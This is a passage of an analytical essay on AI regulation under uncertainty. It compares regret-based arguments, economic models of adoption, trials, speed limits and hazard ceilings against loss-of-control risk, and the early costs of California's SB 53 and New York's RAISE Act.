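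Waiting also requires evidence of the danger to arrive before the harm. This is plausible for scams or unfair hiring software, where the damage appears gradually and a regulator can learn from the first cases. For existential risks, Rinehart writes that "detection is more important than prevention", but outsiders cannot examine an unreleased model without access to it. He objects mainly to hurried state laws and thinks rules on speculative risks belong at the federal level. His reasoning is therefore a poor argument against a federal duty to test models and report dangerous results, since such a duty would make the option to wait more valuable.

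He also counts only the options that a regulator gives up. Waiting to regulate can close off choices too, because nobody can take back a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, once someone steals or publishes them.

### Resilience

In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor asked governments for policies that are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible", which is close to the definition of a no-regret measure. They went further in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, making resilience their overall approach to catastrophic risk and reducing uncertainty a major aim of policy. They warned that drastic steps to control a superintelligent AI would make things much worse if AI turned out to be an ordinary technology.

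Resilience is the ability to limit harm and recover from it, for example by fixing software quickly after discovering an attack. It reduces the loss, L in the table, whatever the cause of the harm. If it halves L to 100, the original measure prevents a loss of only 25 instead of 50, so its break-even probability rises from 0.2 to 0.4. A society that has invested in resilience therefore has less reason to restrict AI.

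However, resilience is also an early measure, because it costs money and has to be in place before the harm. It works best against harms that leave someone able to respond, and would do much less against an irreversible loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor's case for resilience therefore depends partly on their judgement that such an event is unlikely, which is in tension with their view that nobody can estimate its probability. They can reply that they are describing the outcome they find most plausible without assigning it a probability, but a government choosing between resilience and restriction still has to decide how far to trust that judgement.

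They have kept to this position since. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a short Berkman Klein Center notice of their newer essay, reports that they describe the downsides of extraordinary intervention and argue for improving ordinary policymaking, both for AI and for "all future interventions on technological harm". That brings them closer to writers who worry more than they do but also want better institutions first.

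### Building the capacity to act later

Winter and Bullock think governments should avoid heavy regulation for now but prepare to regulate well if it becomes necessary. They assume there is a real possibility that AI will transform society within ten years as much as the industrial revolution did, and that nobody knows what form this will take. They also assume that AI will eventually need government oversight because of its military importance, and that governments will need years to build the capacity for it. Their proposals include reporting duties, audits, whistleblower protection, government testing of models, better security against theft, and much higher pay for technical staff.

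These proposals mostly make late action more effective. Suppose a government could prevent 10% of a loss of 200 by acting late, and that spending 1 on preparation would raise this to 20%. If the risk is real, the preparation prevents an extra 20, so it is worthwhile when the probability that the risk is real is above 0.05. If there is only an even chance of confirming the risk in time, the threshold rises to 0.1.

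Some measures would clearly cost little. Winter and Bullock describe a reporting rule, proposed under President Biden and later abandoned, that would have required about five companies to email the government every few months. They also show how quickly a rigid rule can become ineffective. SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on one whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update the definitions of which models a rule covers.

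They are less convincing on how much to spend. They call for an "almost unlimited" amount of money, effort and political capital, and argue that even if there is a 95% chance that the spending is wasted, the remaining 5% would justify it a thousand times over. A 5% chance covers the cost only if the benefit is at least 20 times the cost, so covering it a thousand times over requires a benefit of 20,000 times the cost. The first few experts a government hires may provide that much benefit, but the ten-thousandth is unlikely to. The argument also overlooks that the government could spend the money on a different safety measure. Political capital is even scarcer than money, since a legislature that passes one AI bill may be unwilling to pass another.

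In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, RAND researchers Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say it is common to argue that being underprepared for advanced AI is worse than being overprepared. They warn that, taken to extremes, this argument can justify "almost any level of precautionary spending". They disclose that large language models did most of the drafting, while human researchers directed, checked and revised the text. Their work is therefore best read as a summary of existing arguments, and it adds little independent weight to any of them.

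Sarma and colleagues recommend robust policies, meaning investments that would be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030, in 2050 or by some unexpected route. These include technical expertise in government, the ability to evaluate AI systems, and channels for international coordination. Strict near-term safety requirements, by contrast, make sense to them only if such AI is coming soon. They admit that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time, even though the government would need them most in that case.

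They also want governments to name developments that would make them reconsider, such as AI systems completing software projects that last several weeks, or automating more than half of AI research. But they advise against automatic responses, because the right response depends on circumstances nobody can foresee. They observe that policy did not change dramatically when AI passed several milestones that once seemed remarkable. That could equally be an argument for committing in advance, because a government that promises only to reconsider can always postpone the decision, as Thoma's work on procrastination suggests. Winter and Bullock are more open to rules that take effect when a stated condition occurs.

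### Which measure an asymmetric downside supports

To see what the asymmetry can establish, suppose a harm from AI would cause a loss of 2,000 and an authority is considering four measures. Each row compares one measure with waiting, using invented figures.

| Measure | Cost | Loss prevented if the risk is real | Regret of waiting if it is real | Regret of acting if it is not | Break-even probability |
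|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | 1 | 20 | 19 | 1 | 0.05 |
| Testing before release | 10 | 100 | 90 | 10 | 0.10 |
| Long pause | 300 | 800 | 500 | 300 | 0.375 |
| Badly designed licence | 50 | 40 | 0 | 50 | none |

The potential loss is the same in every row and far larger than any of the costs, but the regret asymmetry holds for only three of the measures, and these become worthwhile at very different probabilities. If the authority can adopt only one, it should wait when the probability is below 0.05, choose reporting from 0.05 to about 0.11, testing from there to about 0.41, and the pause above that. An advocate who cites only the asymmetric downside has therefore given no reason to prefer one of these measures over another.

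Assuming a larger loss does not solve this. If the loss is 200,000 and each measure prevents the same share of it, even the badly designed licence has a break-even probability of 0.0125. At a probability of 0.03, it also looks like a better choice than incident reporting. With a large enough loss, almost any measure that does some good will pass, which is the danger Sarma and colleagues describe. A long pause should also give up more benefit in that case, if an AI powerful enough to do so much harm could do as much good.

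The policy writers agree more than their general arguments suggest. Bommasani, Casper, Winter, Sarma and their colleagues all favour gathering information and testing models. Rinehart wants detection, and Narayanan and Kapoor want to reduce uncertainty. They agree mainly because these measures impose little burden, and people who disagree about p can still accept a measure with a very low threshold.

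A measure may also cost little because it does little. Casper and colleagues reassure developers that many of the 15 requirements would be trivial for companies that already plan to do similar things. Winter and Bullock say that the state transparency laws essentially require documents like those companies were already producing voluntarily. A rule prevents almost nothing if it only repeats what a company would have done anyway. It makes a difference only for companies that would otherwise have stopped publishing, left out the bad news or never started, so the case for the rule depends on how many of those there are.

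## Economic models of AI regulation under uncertainty

Rinehart expects that waiting will show whether AI is dangerous, but Casper and colleagues expect companies to keep much of the evidence to themselves unless a rule makes them report it. Economists have built models that make such assumptions explicit. In some, society learns about harm as time passes, and in others it learns only when people use the technology. This difference can change the recommended policy from waiting to immediate release, even when the benefits, damage and probabilities are the same.

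### Learning by waiting

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one, such as generative AI, whose output grows faster. At first, nobody knows whether there will be a disaster, in which the new technology turns out to have many harmful uses. If there is one, every sector using the technology suffers damage in proportion to the technology's capabilities, and some of these sectors cannot switch back. For example, schools may be unable to give up language models even after it becomes clear that the models harm learning.

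Each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In their illustration, the initial probability is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average to arrive. After t quiet years the probability is

0.2e^(−0.05t) / (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.05t)),

which is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when its immediate gain from the new technology exceeds

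(probability that a disaster is coming) × (yearly rate of arrival) × (chance of being unable to switch back) × (loss if it cannot).

The gain grows as the new technology improves relative to the old one, while the first factor shrinks. The least dangerous sectors therefore switch first, and adoption speeds up later, when society is fairly sure that no disaster is coming. This gradual adoption reflects the option value of delaying an irreversible step, applied across many sectors.

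Acemoglu and Lensman assume that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, that half the sectors cannot switch back, and that the old technology grows by 2% a year. With a discount rate of 4%, their formula gives the following path:

| Growth of the new technology | Sectors using it after 20 years | After 40 years | Full adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.6% a year | 3% | 78% | about 43 years |
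| 3.8% a year | 5% | 30% | about 59 years |

The more promising technology takes longer to spread for two reasons. Its potential damage grows as fast as its capabilities, and delay reduces the present value of output only slightly when output grows almost as fast as people discount the future. The second reason depends heavily on the numbers, because the 3.8% growth rate is very close to the 4% discount rate. At a discount rate of 5%, the same formula gives full adoption after about 32 years for the faster technology and 36 for the slower one, so the order reverses. The result also requires the damage to exceed what the sector produces with the technology. When the damage is smaller, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

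Without regulation, firms adopt AI too early because they bear only part of the damage it may cause. Sectors may also adopt it in the wrong order. AI-generated disinformation could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for a social media platform, so a dangerous sector might be among the first. A tax on using AI can correct both problems if the government sets each sector's rate to match the expected damage that its firms do not bear. A single rate for all sectors can delay adoption but cannot change the order. If the government cannot set separate rates, it can still improve on having no regulation by banning AI in the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen.

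All this advice assumes that society learns at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman think this is reasonable because people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help people learn, or might itself raise the risk, but they leave both possibilities for later work.

### Learning by use

*How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) changes that assumption. In its two-period model, using AI brings a benefit b in each period and, if AI is harmful, a larger damage d. A planner chooses what share of the economy adopts AI in the first period. If AI is harmful, the chance of finding out before the second period equals that share, so a planner who allows no adoption learns nothing.

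Suppose the benefit is 1, the damage is 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any prospect of learning, the planner should adopt AI only if the probability of harm, p, is below 1/4. With learning, full adoption in the first period reveals the truth, and the planner can then continue or stop. Its expected value is

1 − 4p + 0.9(1 − p),

which is positive if p is below 1.9/4.9, or about 0.39. At p = 0.3, full adoption loses 0.2 on average in the first period but earns 0.63 in the second, because the planner continues only if AI is safe. (The manuscript prints a higher threshold, apparently because of a sign error, but the argument is unaffected.)

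Gans compares this with "lab learning", his name for Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence arrives even without adoption. The table applies his model to two planners, one who would adopt AI if no learning were possible and one who would not. The table assumes a laboratory finds a real harm half the time.

| Adoption in the first period | p = 0.20, reversible | p = 0.20, irreversible | p = 0.27, reversible | p = 0.27, irreversible |
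|---|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 |
| Lab learning | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Learning by use | 100% | 69% | 100% | 45% |

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning by use makes the optimistic planner more cautious and the pessimistic planner less so. Lab learning never increases adoption in the first period, because it produces evidence without anyone having to use AI. At p = 0.27 with reversible adoption, the best choice is to keep AI off the market if lab research can reveal the harm, and to release it everywhere if only use can reveal it.

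Which assumption is better depends on the harm. Laboratory tests work well when a product behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as drugs and building materials mostly do. Gans thinks they work less well when the effect depends on how people respond. For example, generative AI might demotivate students by making assessment harder, but over time it might also give them personalised teaching, which a short test would miss. By contrast, testers can find out whether a model can write working attack software without releasing it to the public. A single policy for all AI harms would therefore be too slow for some and too hasty for others.

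In Gans's model, mitigation such as spending on cybersecurity or retraining reduces the damage from early adoption if AI proves harmful, but it also makes the information from early adoption less valuable. Gans finds that when learning comes from use and adoption is reversible, mitigation weakens the argument for speeding up adoption in order to learn.

Gans's model supports a full release partly because it gives a release to 1% of the economy only a 1% chance of revealing a real harm. Project Syndicate's *The Right Way to Regulate AI* recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, to find harms while the damage can still be limited. For that to work, small experiments must be much more informative than they are in Gans's model.

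### Testing on a limited group

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that the first users of an algorithm reveal the most about its harms. A developer can release the algorithm to everyone or first try it on a limited group. The chance that the trial produces useful information is (n/κ)^α, where n is the number of users, κ is the number that guarantees information, and α is less than 1. If κ is a million and α is one half, 10,000 users give a 10% chance and 250,000 give a 50% chance. As α approaches zero, even a tiny trial is almost certain to produce useful information. Slowing the release therefore need not slow the discovery of harm very much.

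In this model, developers ignore most of the harm that falls on other people, and they are more optimistic than society about how large it will be. The usual remedy for the first problem is to make developers pay for the harm, but this fails when they are also more optimistic than society. Suppose a release would bring a benefit of 60 and society expects it to cause harm of 100, while the developer expects harm of 20. Even if the developer is liable for all the harm, it expects to pay only 20, so it releases the algorithm. A tax charged in advance, based on the regulator's estimate, would also have to correct for the developer's beliefs about what a trial will show. The regulator cannot observe those beliefs, and developers would gain by pretending to be more pessimistic than they are.

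Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend a two-stage rule. The regulator first allows a full release or requires a trial, and after a trial it approves or withdraws the algorithm. This achieves the best result in their model without requiring the regulator to know what the developer believes. The rule also limits the size of the trial, because a developer that exaggerates the value of the information relative to the harm would otherwise test on too many people. If α is one half, the best sample size grows with the square of that ratio, so a developer that overstates the ratio by a factor of two chooses a trial four times as large, up to the number that guarantees information.

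The original version, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), concluded that neither mandatory testing nor regulatory approval was enough. It recommended combining testing with liability, which came close to the best result when testing was cheap. A government following the original would have written a different law from one following the later version, although both start from uncertainty about the same kind of harm.

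Financial regulators in more than 50 jurisdictions allow limited trials of this kind, in which firms try new products on a few customers under supervision. Guerreiro and colleagues say that when they first presented their work, people doubted that an AI developer would restrict its own release to learn about risks to society. They now cite Anthropic, which in April 2026 gave only selected users access to Claude Mythos Preview.

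Their result has two weaknesses. First, they judge welfare by the regulator's beliefs, so a wrongly pessimistic regulator will withdraw useful products and they will still count this as the best outcome. Second, if harm from the first release were irreversible, for example because users could copy and keep the AI model, the information would come too late to help.

### A speed limit that adapts

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a developer who chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and cannot scale it back down. Society learns something about whether the technology is good or bad from each increase in scale, and may also learn from the passage of time. Some side effects appear only after the technology has reached a certain scale and enough time has passed, so neither kind of learning can fully replace the other.

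The developer undervalues social harm, or gains more than its share if the technology turns out well. Suppose that scaling up brings society and the developer 10 each if the technology is good. If it is bad, society loses 30 but the developer only 6. Leaving aside the value of waiting for news, society would want to stop if the probability that the technology is bad is above 10/40, or 25%, while the developer would continue until it reached 10/16, or about 63%. The regulator may also not know what the developer has learned or exactly how it weighs the harm.

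Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator first works out, using only its own information, how fast it would scale up the technology if it were in direct control. It then forbids the developer to go faster but lets it go slower. The limit adapts to new evidence, rising more quickly after good news and staying where it is after bad news.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no other rule in a broad class, which includes taxes, gives a better guarantee in the worst case. The proof has two parts:

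1. The developer might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. The regulator then cannot do better than its own plan, so no rule can guarantee more than that plan would achieve.
2. The developer might know more and choose to go slower than the cap. But it cares less about harm than society does, so news bad enough to slow it down would worry society even more. On average, society is therefore at least as well off as under the regulator's plan.

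The speed limit thus guarantees at least the result of the regulator's own plan, and any extra caution by the developer improves on it. This argument assumes that the developer is less cautious than the regulator. A developer that feared lawsuits or bad publicity more than society feared the harm might hold back a useful technology, and a speed limit would not prevent that.

Several rules give the same guarantee, but Koh and Sanguanmoo show that the speed limit is the only one the regulator would not later want to replace. Suppose another rule sets the same cap but also pays the developer a bonus for reaching it. A developer with slightly bad news might then continue just to collect the bonus. A regulator free to change the rule would cancel the bonus, because doing so would never leave society worse off and would sometimes persuade the developer to stop. A rule that penalised the developer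 for reaching the cap would not give the guarantee, since it could discourage progress that the regulator wanted. Excluding rules with such bonuses or penalties leaves only the speed limit. The proof of uniqueness assumes that the technology has a finite number of possible levels.

This makes the speed limit unusually easy to sustain, because the regulator does not have to commit to it in advance. Thoma's procrastinating authority is a different problem. The proof applies to a regulator who always chooses what is best for society given the evidence, but an official under pressure from industry or a rival country may not do so.

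The guarantee also covers less than "worst case" suggests. It protects the regulator against whatever the developer might know or want, but the regulator still needs a probability that the technology is bad and an estimate of the harm. The theorem does not specify what pace of deployment is too fast.

### A hazard ceiling with a deadline

Waiting also gives developers time to make a technology safer. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that their result still holds if a bad technology may become good while the developer waits. The economist Li Gan builds a model around this possibility in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026). Gan asks whether a government can promise both to keep the danger from AI below a ceiling and not to delay development past a deadline, when nobody knows how productive safety research is.

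In his model, an AI company divides its computing power among customers, research that makes its AI models more capable, and safety research. The catastrophe is an irreversible loss of human control, and its hazard is how likely it is to occur in a given month if it has not occurred already. Safety research produces knowledge that reduces the hazard from every later AI model. The productivity of safety research plays much the same role as effectiveness does in the four-cell table.

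The numbers come mostly from the AI Futures Project, which publishes forecasts and policy proposals about AI. It estimates that, at full speed, AI would take 18 months to go from fully automating software engineering to outperforming the best human experts at almost everything, with a 75% chance of catastrophe along the way. It estimates that strict government limits on risk would reduce that chance to about 40%, and that the leading companies could delay for about a year before a rival caught up. Gan treats the 40% as the result of a year-long pause at the start. This requires a month of safety research at the usual level to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. He calls this the fitted productivity and sets it to 1.

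Gan describes his figures as what the forecasters' judgements imply. None of these inputs was measured, and nobody has observed how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI.

The ceiling in his example is a hazard of 0.0492 a month for three companies together, which means a 4.8% chance of catastrophe in a month. Without any safety research, merely operating the final model would have a hazard of 2.82 a month, or a 94% chance. The promise can be kept only if the following sums work out:

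- The company has to reduce the hazard by a factor of 2.82/0.0492, or about 57. That is the same as halving it 5.8 times.
- If the company puts all its computing power into safety research at the fitted productivity, each halving takes 2.9 months, so the full reduction takes about 17.2 months.
- Development at full speed takes 18 months and the deadline allows 12 more, so 30 months are available.
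- If research is less productive, the 17.2 months grow in proportion. They exceed 30 when productivity is below 17.2/30, or about 0.57 of the fitted value.

A regulator that cannot rule out a productivity below 0.57 therefore cannot make both promises, whatever rule it adopts. Even at 0.57 the promises may be impossible to keep, because the calculation sets aside no computing power for developing the model.

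Gan then considers a policy he calls "learn-then-replay", in which the company spends the first year on safety research alone. Its computing power quadruples during that year, so it can then repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether any policy could keep both.

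Learn-then-replay leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe at a productivity of 0.69. Full speed leaves a 75% chance at the higher, fitted productivity, so the comparison slightly favours full speed. Under learn-then-replay, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years and all of it over the first two, because they get nothing until development ends after 30 months. The model assumes that companies follow the rule, but it is hard to imagine them accepting this.

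Gan does not weigh the lost services against the lower risk, but a rough comparison is possible. Nearly all of the services' five-year value comes after the dangerous period. If a catastrophe ends all services, full speed therefore delivers an average of 25% of the possible value, and learn-then-replay delivers 92% of 87%, or about 80%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed were instead 10%, the top of the range of medians that Gan reports from surveys of AI researchers, the figures would be 90% and about 86%. Judged by five years of services alone, learn-then-replay is worthwhile when that chance is above roughly 14%. People would lose far more than five years of services in a catastrophe, so the true threshold should be much lower.

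If better evidence let the regulator rule out productivity below the fitted value, the company could meet the ceiling after only 7.5 months of pure safety research and continue serving customers during development. The loss would fall from 13% of five-year services to 4.1%.

The ceiling by itself promises less than it seems to. A company that stayed exactly at the limit for 30 months would have a total chance of catastrophe of

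1 − e^(−0.0492 × 30) ≈ 77%,

slightly more than at full speed. The risk under learn-then-replay is much lower because the hazard stays far below the ceiling for most of the time. A government that cares about the total risk should probably limit the total as well as the monthly rate.

### When slowing down adds danger

Gan separates two kinds of hazard. The first comes from operating a model and grows the longer the model is in use. The second comes from each advance to a stronger model, whose properties nobody yet knows, and depends on how far capability rises, not how fast. Slowing development prolongs exposure to the first hazard and leaves the second unchanged, so it makes people safer only if they use the extra time to learn something or build protection.

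In the extreme case where safety research achieves nothing, a rule that slows development by reserving most computing power for customers and safety raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Requiring companies to do their research with 21-month-old models raises it by 16.8 points, because most of the added delay comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

A 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even if nobody learns anything from it, because the company resumes with more computing power and spends less time at each dangerous level. The same pause raises the risk if it begins after month 12.8. The benefit of an early pause would shrink or disappear if very rapid advances were more dangerous than gradual ones, which the model excludes.

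If safety research works, a pause at the start is usually the best choice in the model. But if stronger AI systems make safety research three times as productive, and half of what researchers learned from the early models becomes useless for the later ones, the best time to start a year-long pause moves to about month nine of the 18. Waiting until then reduces the chance of catastrophe by 47.9 percentage points instead of 44.8, so pausing at the start is still nearly as effective.

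The promises are also harder to keep if knowledge is lost as AI advances. If half of it is lost, learn-then-replay needs more than twice the productivity that the simple calculation suggests, whereas in the main scenario it needs 21% more. Research on current models is therefore a good reason for delay only if it will help protect people from future ones.

A rule that fixes the share of computing power for each use sets the dates of development in advance, so an error in forecasting how well safety research works changes the risk. A hazard ceiling limits the risk, and the same error changes the length of the delay. If the productivity of safety research is half the fitted value, companies under the ceiling fall 25 months behind instead of 12, and at a quarter of that value they fall 52 months behind. A government more worried about a rival than about an accident would reasonably prefer fixed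 shares.

### How much risk to accept

The economist Charles Jones asks whether the growth that AI might bring is worth any risk of extinction. Acemoglu and Lensman report that in his 2023 model, the answer depends mainly on how averse people are to risk and on whether there is a limit to how much better off consumption can make them.

An example with invented figures shows why. Suppose that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in it, and that AI will either multiply their consumption or kill everyone. The table gives the highest chance of extinction they would accept, where γ is the coefficient of relative risk aversion.

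| γ | If consumption rises tenfold | If it rises a hundredfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28% | 43% |
| 2 | 13% | 14% |
| 3 | 8% | 8% |

When γ is 1, wellbeing rises without limit as consumption grows, so a large enough increase in consumption can justify almost any risk. When γ is 2 or more, wellbeing has an upper limit, and people who are already rich would be risking their lives for a very small gain. Even a very high growth forecast therefore would not persuade someone with a high γ to accept the risk.

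In Gollier and colleagues' model, by contrast, a γ above 1 weakened the case for caution. The two results are compatible because that model was about the effect of expecting to learn more, not about how much risk to accept.

In later work, as Gan describes it, Jones asks how much to spend on reducing existential risk. Under the break-even formula, the answer depends on how bad extinction would be, how likely it is, and how much of the risk the spending removes. If people consider extinction as bad as losing 200 years of consumption, and the risk is 1%, the expected loss is two years of consumption. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk is then worth up to 20% of one year's consumption, but a programme that removes only a thousandth is worth up to 0.2%.

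### People who are alive now

These models mostly leave out the harm that delay can do. In a 2026 working paper, the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when superintelligence should arrive if only the interests of people who already exist count. If advanced AI would cure fatal diseases, some of these people will die of them during a delay, even if the delay makes the technology safer for everyone else.

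Gan uses a condition for pausing that he traces partly to Bostrom. A month's pause is worthwhile if

(share of later hazard that a month of research removes) × (hazard still ahead) > (hazard of the current model during that month).

At the start of his scenario, the left side is 0.086 × 1.386, or about 0.119, and the right side is 0.002, so a month reduces hazard by about 0.117. The benefit shrinks as development proceeds and becomes negative after month 15.9, when the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

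If we add ordinary mortality to the right side and assume, most favourably to speed, that AI would end all other causes of death as soon as it was complete, someone with a 1% chance of dying each year loses about 0.0008 from each month of delay. This is far less than 0.117. The result is closer if AI is less dangerous. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 5%, the first month of delay saves only about 0.0043, which is still well above 0.0008 but about what a person with a 5% yearly chance of dying would lose by waiting.

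Young and old people could therefore reasonably disagree about a pause even if they agreed on all the probabilities. The old have a stronger reason for speed. The calculation ignores future generations, who have a stronger reason for caution than either group. Bostrom also warns that a pause can backfire if companies accumulate unused computing power and then advance very quickly when the pause ends.

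### Assumptions that reverse the advice

Several of these models show developers moving too fast when nobody regulates them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Acemoglu, Guerreiro, Koh and their co-authors all assume that developers bear only part of the harm they cause, and the excessive speed follows almost automatically from that assumption. None of them tests whether real developers undervalue the harm, or by how much.

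The economists differ more in what they would have a government do:

| Model | Where the knowledge comes from | Advice | What would reverse or defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu and Lensman | the passage of time | adopt gradually, with the most dangerous sectors last | harm that appears only through use, when adoption is reversible |
| Gans | use | adopt quickly if it is possible to stop | laboratory tests that find the harm first |
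| Guerreiro and colleagues | a trial on some users | test, then approve or withdraw | a first release that nobody can undo |
| Koh and Sanguanmoo | both use and time | cap the speed and adjust the cap | a developer more cautious than society |
| Gan | safety research | learn first, then develop | research that achieves little or soon becomes obsolete |

Some of the disagreement between the economic models disappears when each is applied to the kind of harm it suits. A company can test for dangerous biological or hacking skills before release, so Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption is reasonable for these risks, and waiting for test results only delays the release. The effects of chatbots on schools or elections depend on how millions of people behave, so limited releases are a better way to learn about them, provided the authority can still withdraw the product. The same AI system may pose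 both kinds of risk, in which case its developer can test it privately for the first and then release it in stages to study the second.

The models are much less useful for loss of control. Waiting and small trials may both fail to reveal it in advance, and a full release might reveal it only when it is too late to stop. Safety research is then the main reason to expect delay to help, so the most important quantity is the productivity of that research, which Gan treats as unknown. In his model, a regulator who cannot put a lower limit on that productivity cannot honestly promise both safety and speed.

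None of these models uses minimax regret. Koh and Sanguanmoo, like Gan, look for guarantees, which is closer to maximin, and the others maximise expected welfare with a single set of probabilities. Those probabilities have little evidence behind them. Acemoglu and Lensman got their 20% figure by doubling the median answer in a survey about existential risk, to allow for lesser disasters. With 2% instead, their formula would have the slower of the two technologies spread to every sector after about 14 years rather than 43. Adoption would still be gradual, but a government following the model would regulate for only about a third as long.

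## What early AI oversight has cost

Every model of this kind needs a figure for what early action costs. Legislatures and AI companies have now adopted enough early measures to allow a rough estimate. If the feared risk proves unreal, the regret is the cost that remains after the measures are repealed, minus any side benefits. Governments publish their own expected spending, but estimates of companies' spending are mostly guesswork, and hardly anyone has measured the research or products that a rule prevented.

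### Disclosure and incident reporting

The lightest binding measures are state transparency laws. California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of the risks from using their models internally. They must also protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days.

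New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect in January 2027. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the law covers companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or within 24 if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, register with the state and file quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use. Fines on these large developers can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

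The cost to the state is small. California's Assembly Committee on Appropriations (2025) reported that the Department of Justice expected SB 53 to cost it $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, for eight staff and outside consultants. That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, which sent incident reports to the Attorney General and required outside audits from 2030. New York makes large developers pay assessments to the state, so developers there will probably bear some of the state's costs as well as their own.

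The burden on developers is less certain. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models how long a developer would need to comply with the RAISE Act as it stood in June 2025. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These figures are guesses rather than measurements, and the law has since changed. The earlier bill required regular outside audits and forbade the release of "unreasonably" risky models. The National Law Review's list of the final law's main requirements omits both but includes registration and quarterly filings.

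Even the highest of these figures, 2,810 hours, is small for the companies concerned. At $100.61 an hour, the wage for lawyers in a California cost study, that time would cost about $283,000, less than 0.06% of the revenue of the smallest company that bears the full set of duties. At $395 an hour, the highest market rate Rinehart quotes elsewhere, it would cost $1.1 million, or about 0.2% of that revenue.

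In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart also compares language models' estimates with an official one, for the abandoned federal reporting rule that Winter and Bullock describe. The government estimated that the rule would take 5,000 hours a year for all companies together, and expected it to cover between zero and 15 companies. Dividing by 15 gives 333 hours per company, while three chatbots' estimates were 280, 380 and 1,140. Rinehart concludes that official estimates may be too low. But Winter and Bullock put the number of companies at about five, which would make the official figure 1,000 hours each, close to the highest chatbot estimate.

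Industry groups told the government that 5,000 hours was far too low. The chief executive of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested that the rule could cost a company between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Rinehart is right that official estimates of paperwork are unreliable, though they can be too high as well as too low. In 2018 federal auditors found one estimate that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

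Even if the catastrophic risks turn out not to be real, these laws will have produced some useful information. Incident reports can reveal ordinary faults, and New York's new oversight office will publish an annual summary of these reports. The laws are also fairly easy to change. According to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version the following March, nine months before it was due to take effect. Congress could also override state laws, and a draft federal bill described in DLA Piper's *US Federal* would displace some of them. But the bill would add its own reporting duties and compulsory audits, so developers would still have compliance costs.

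### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California is a rare example of a government that rejected one early measure and adopted another a year later. SB 1047 would have created a state board and made developers meet testing and reporting requirements before training, using or releasing the most advanced models. After Governor Newsom vetoed it, legislators built some of the California Report's recommendations into SB 53. Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models* (2025) gives the final votes as 29–8 in the Senate and 45–7 in the Assembly.

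Waiting led to a lighter law, but it is less clear that it improved knowledge of the risk. In his veto message, Newsom objected that SB 1047 applied strict standards to large models even when they performed "the most basic functions", and ignored whether anyone used them in high-risk settings. SB 53 also selects developers by computing power and revenue, regardless of how people use their models. The objection matters less now because publishing a framework is much less burdensome than meeting a testing requirement. The Business Software Alliance (2025), the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet still opposed SB 53 despite its lighter duties.

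The veto left California without a law of this kind for about a year. No AI catastrophe like those SB 1047 was meant to prevent occurred in 2025, so the delay probably did little harm. But one year without a catastrophe is weak evidence about the risk, because if the chance were 5% a year, 19 years out of 20 would pass without one.

The larger possible harm from the veto of SB 1047 continues, because California still lacks whatever protection compulsory testing would have given. SB 53 is a different measure that costs less and is probably less effective. People who describe it as proof that waiting worked are comparing the two bills' costs but not the harm each would prevent.

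### Audits and broad statutes

Illinois's SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027, goes further than the California and New York laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that SB 315 combines similar duties with independent audits of compliance. An audit costs more than a self-written report because the developer has to pay outsiders, and it also requires giving them access to the developer's records. It may reveal ordinary security problems even if the catastrophic risk is not real. But a compliance audit can show that a company follows its safety plan without showing that the plan is good.

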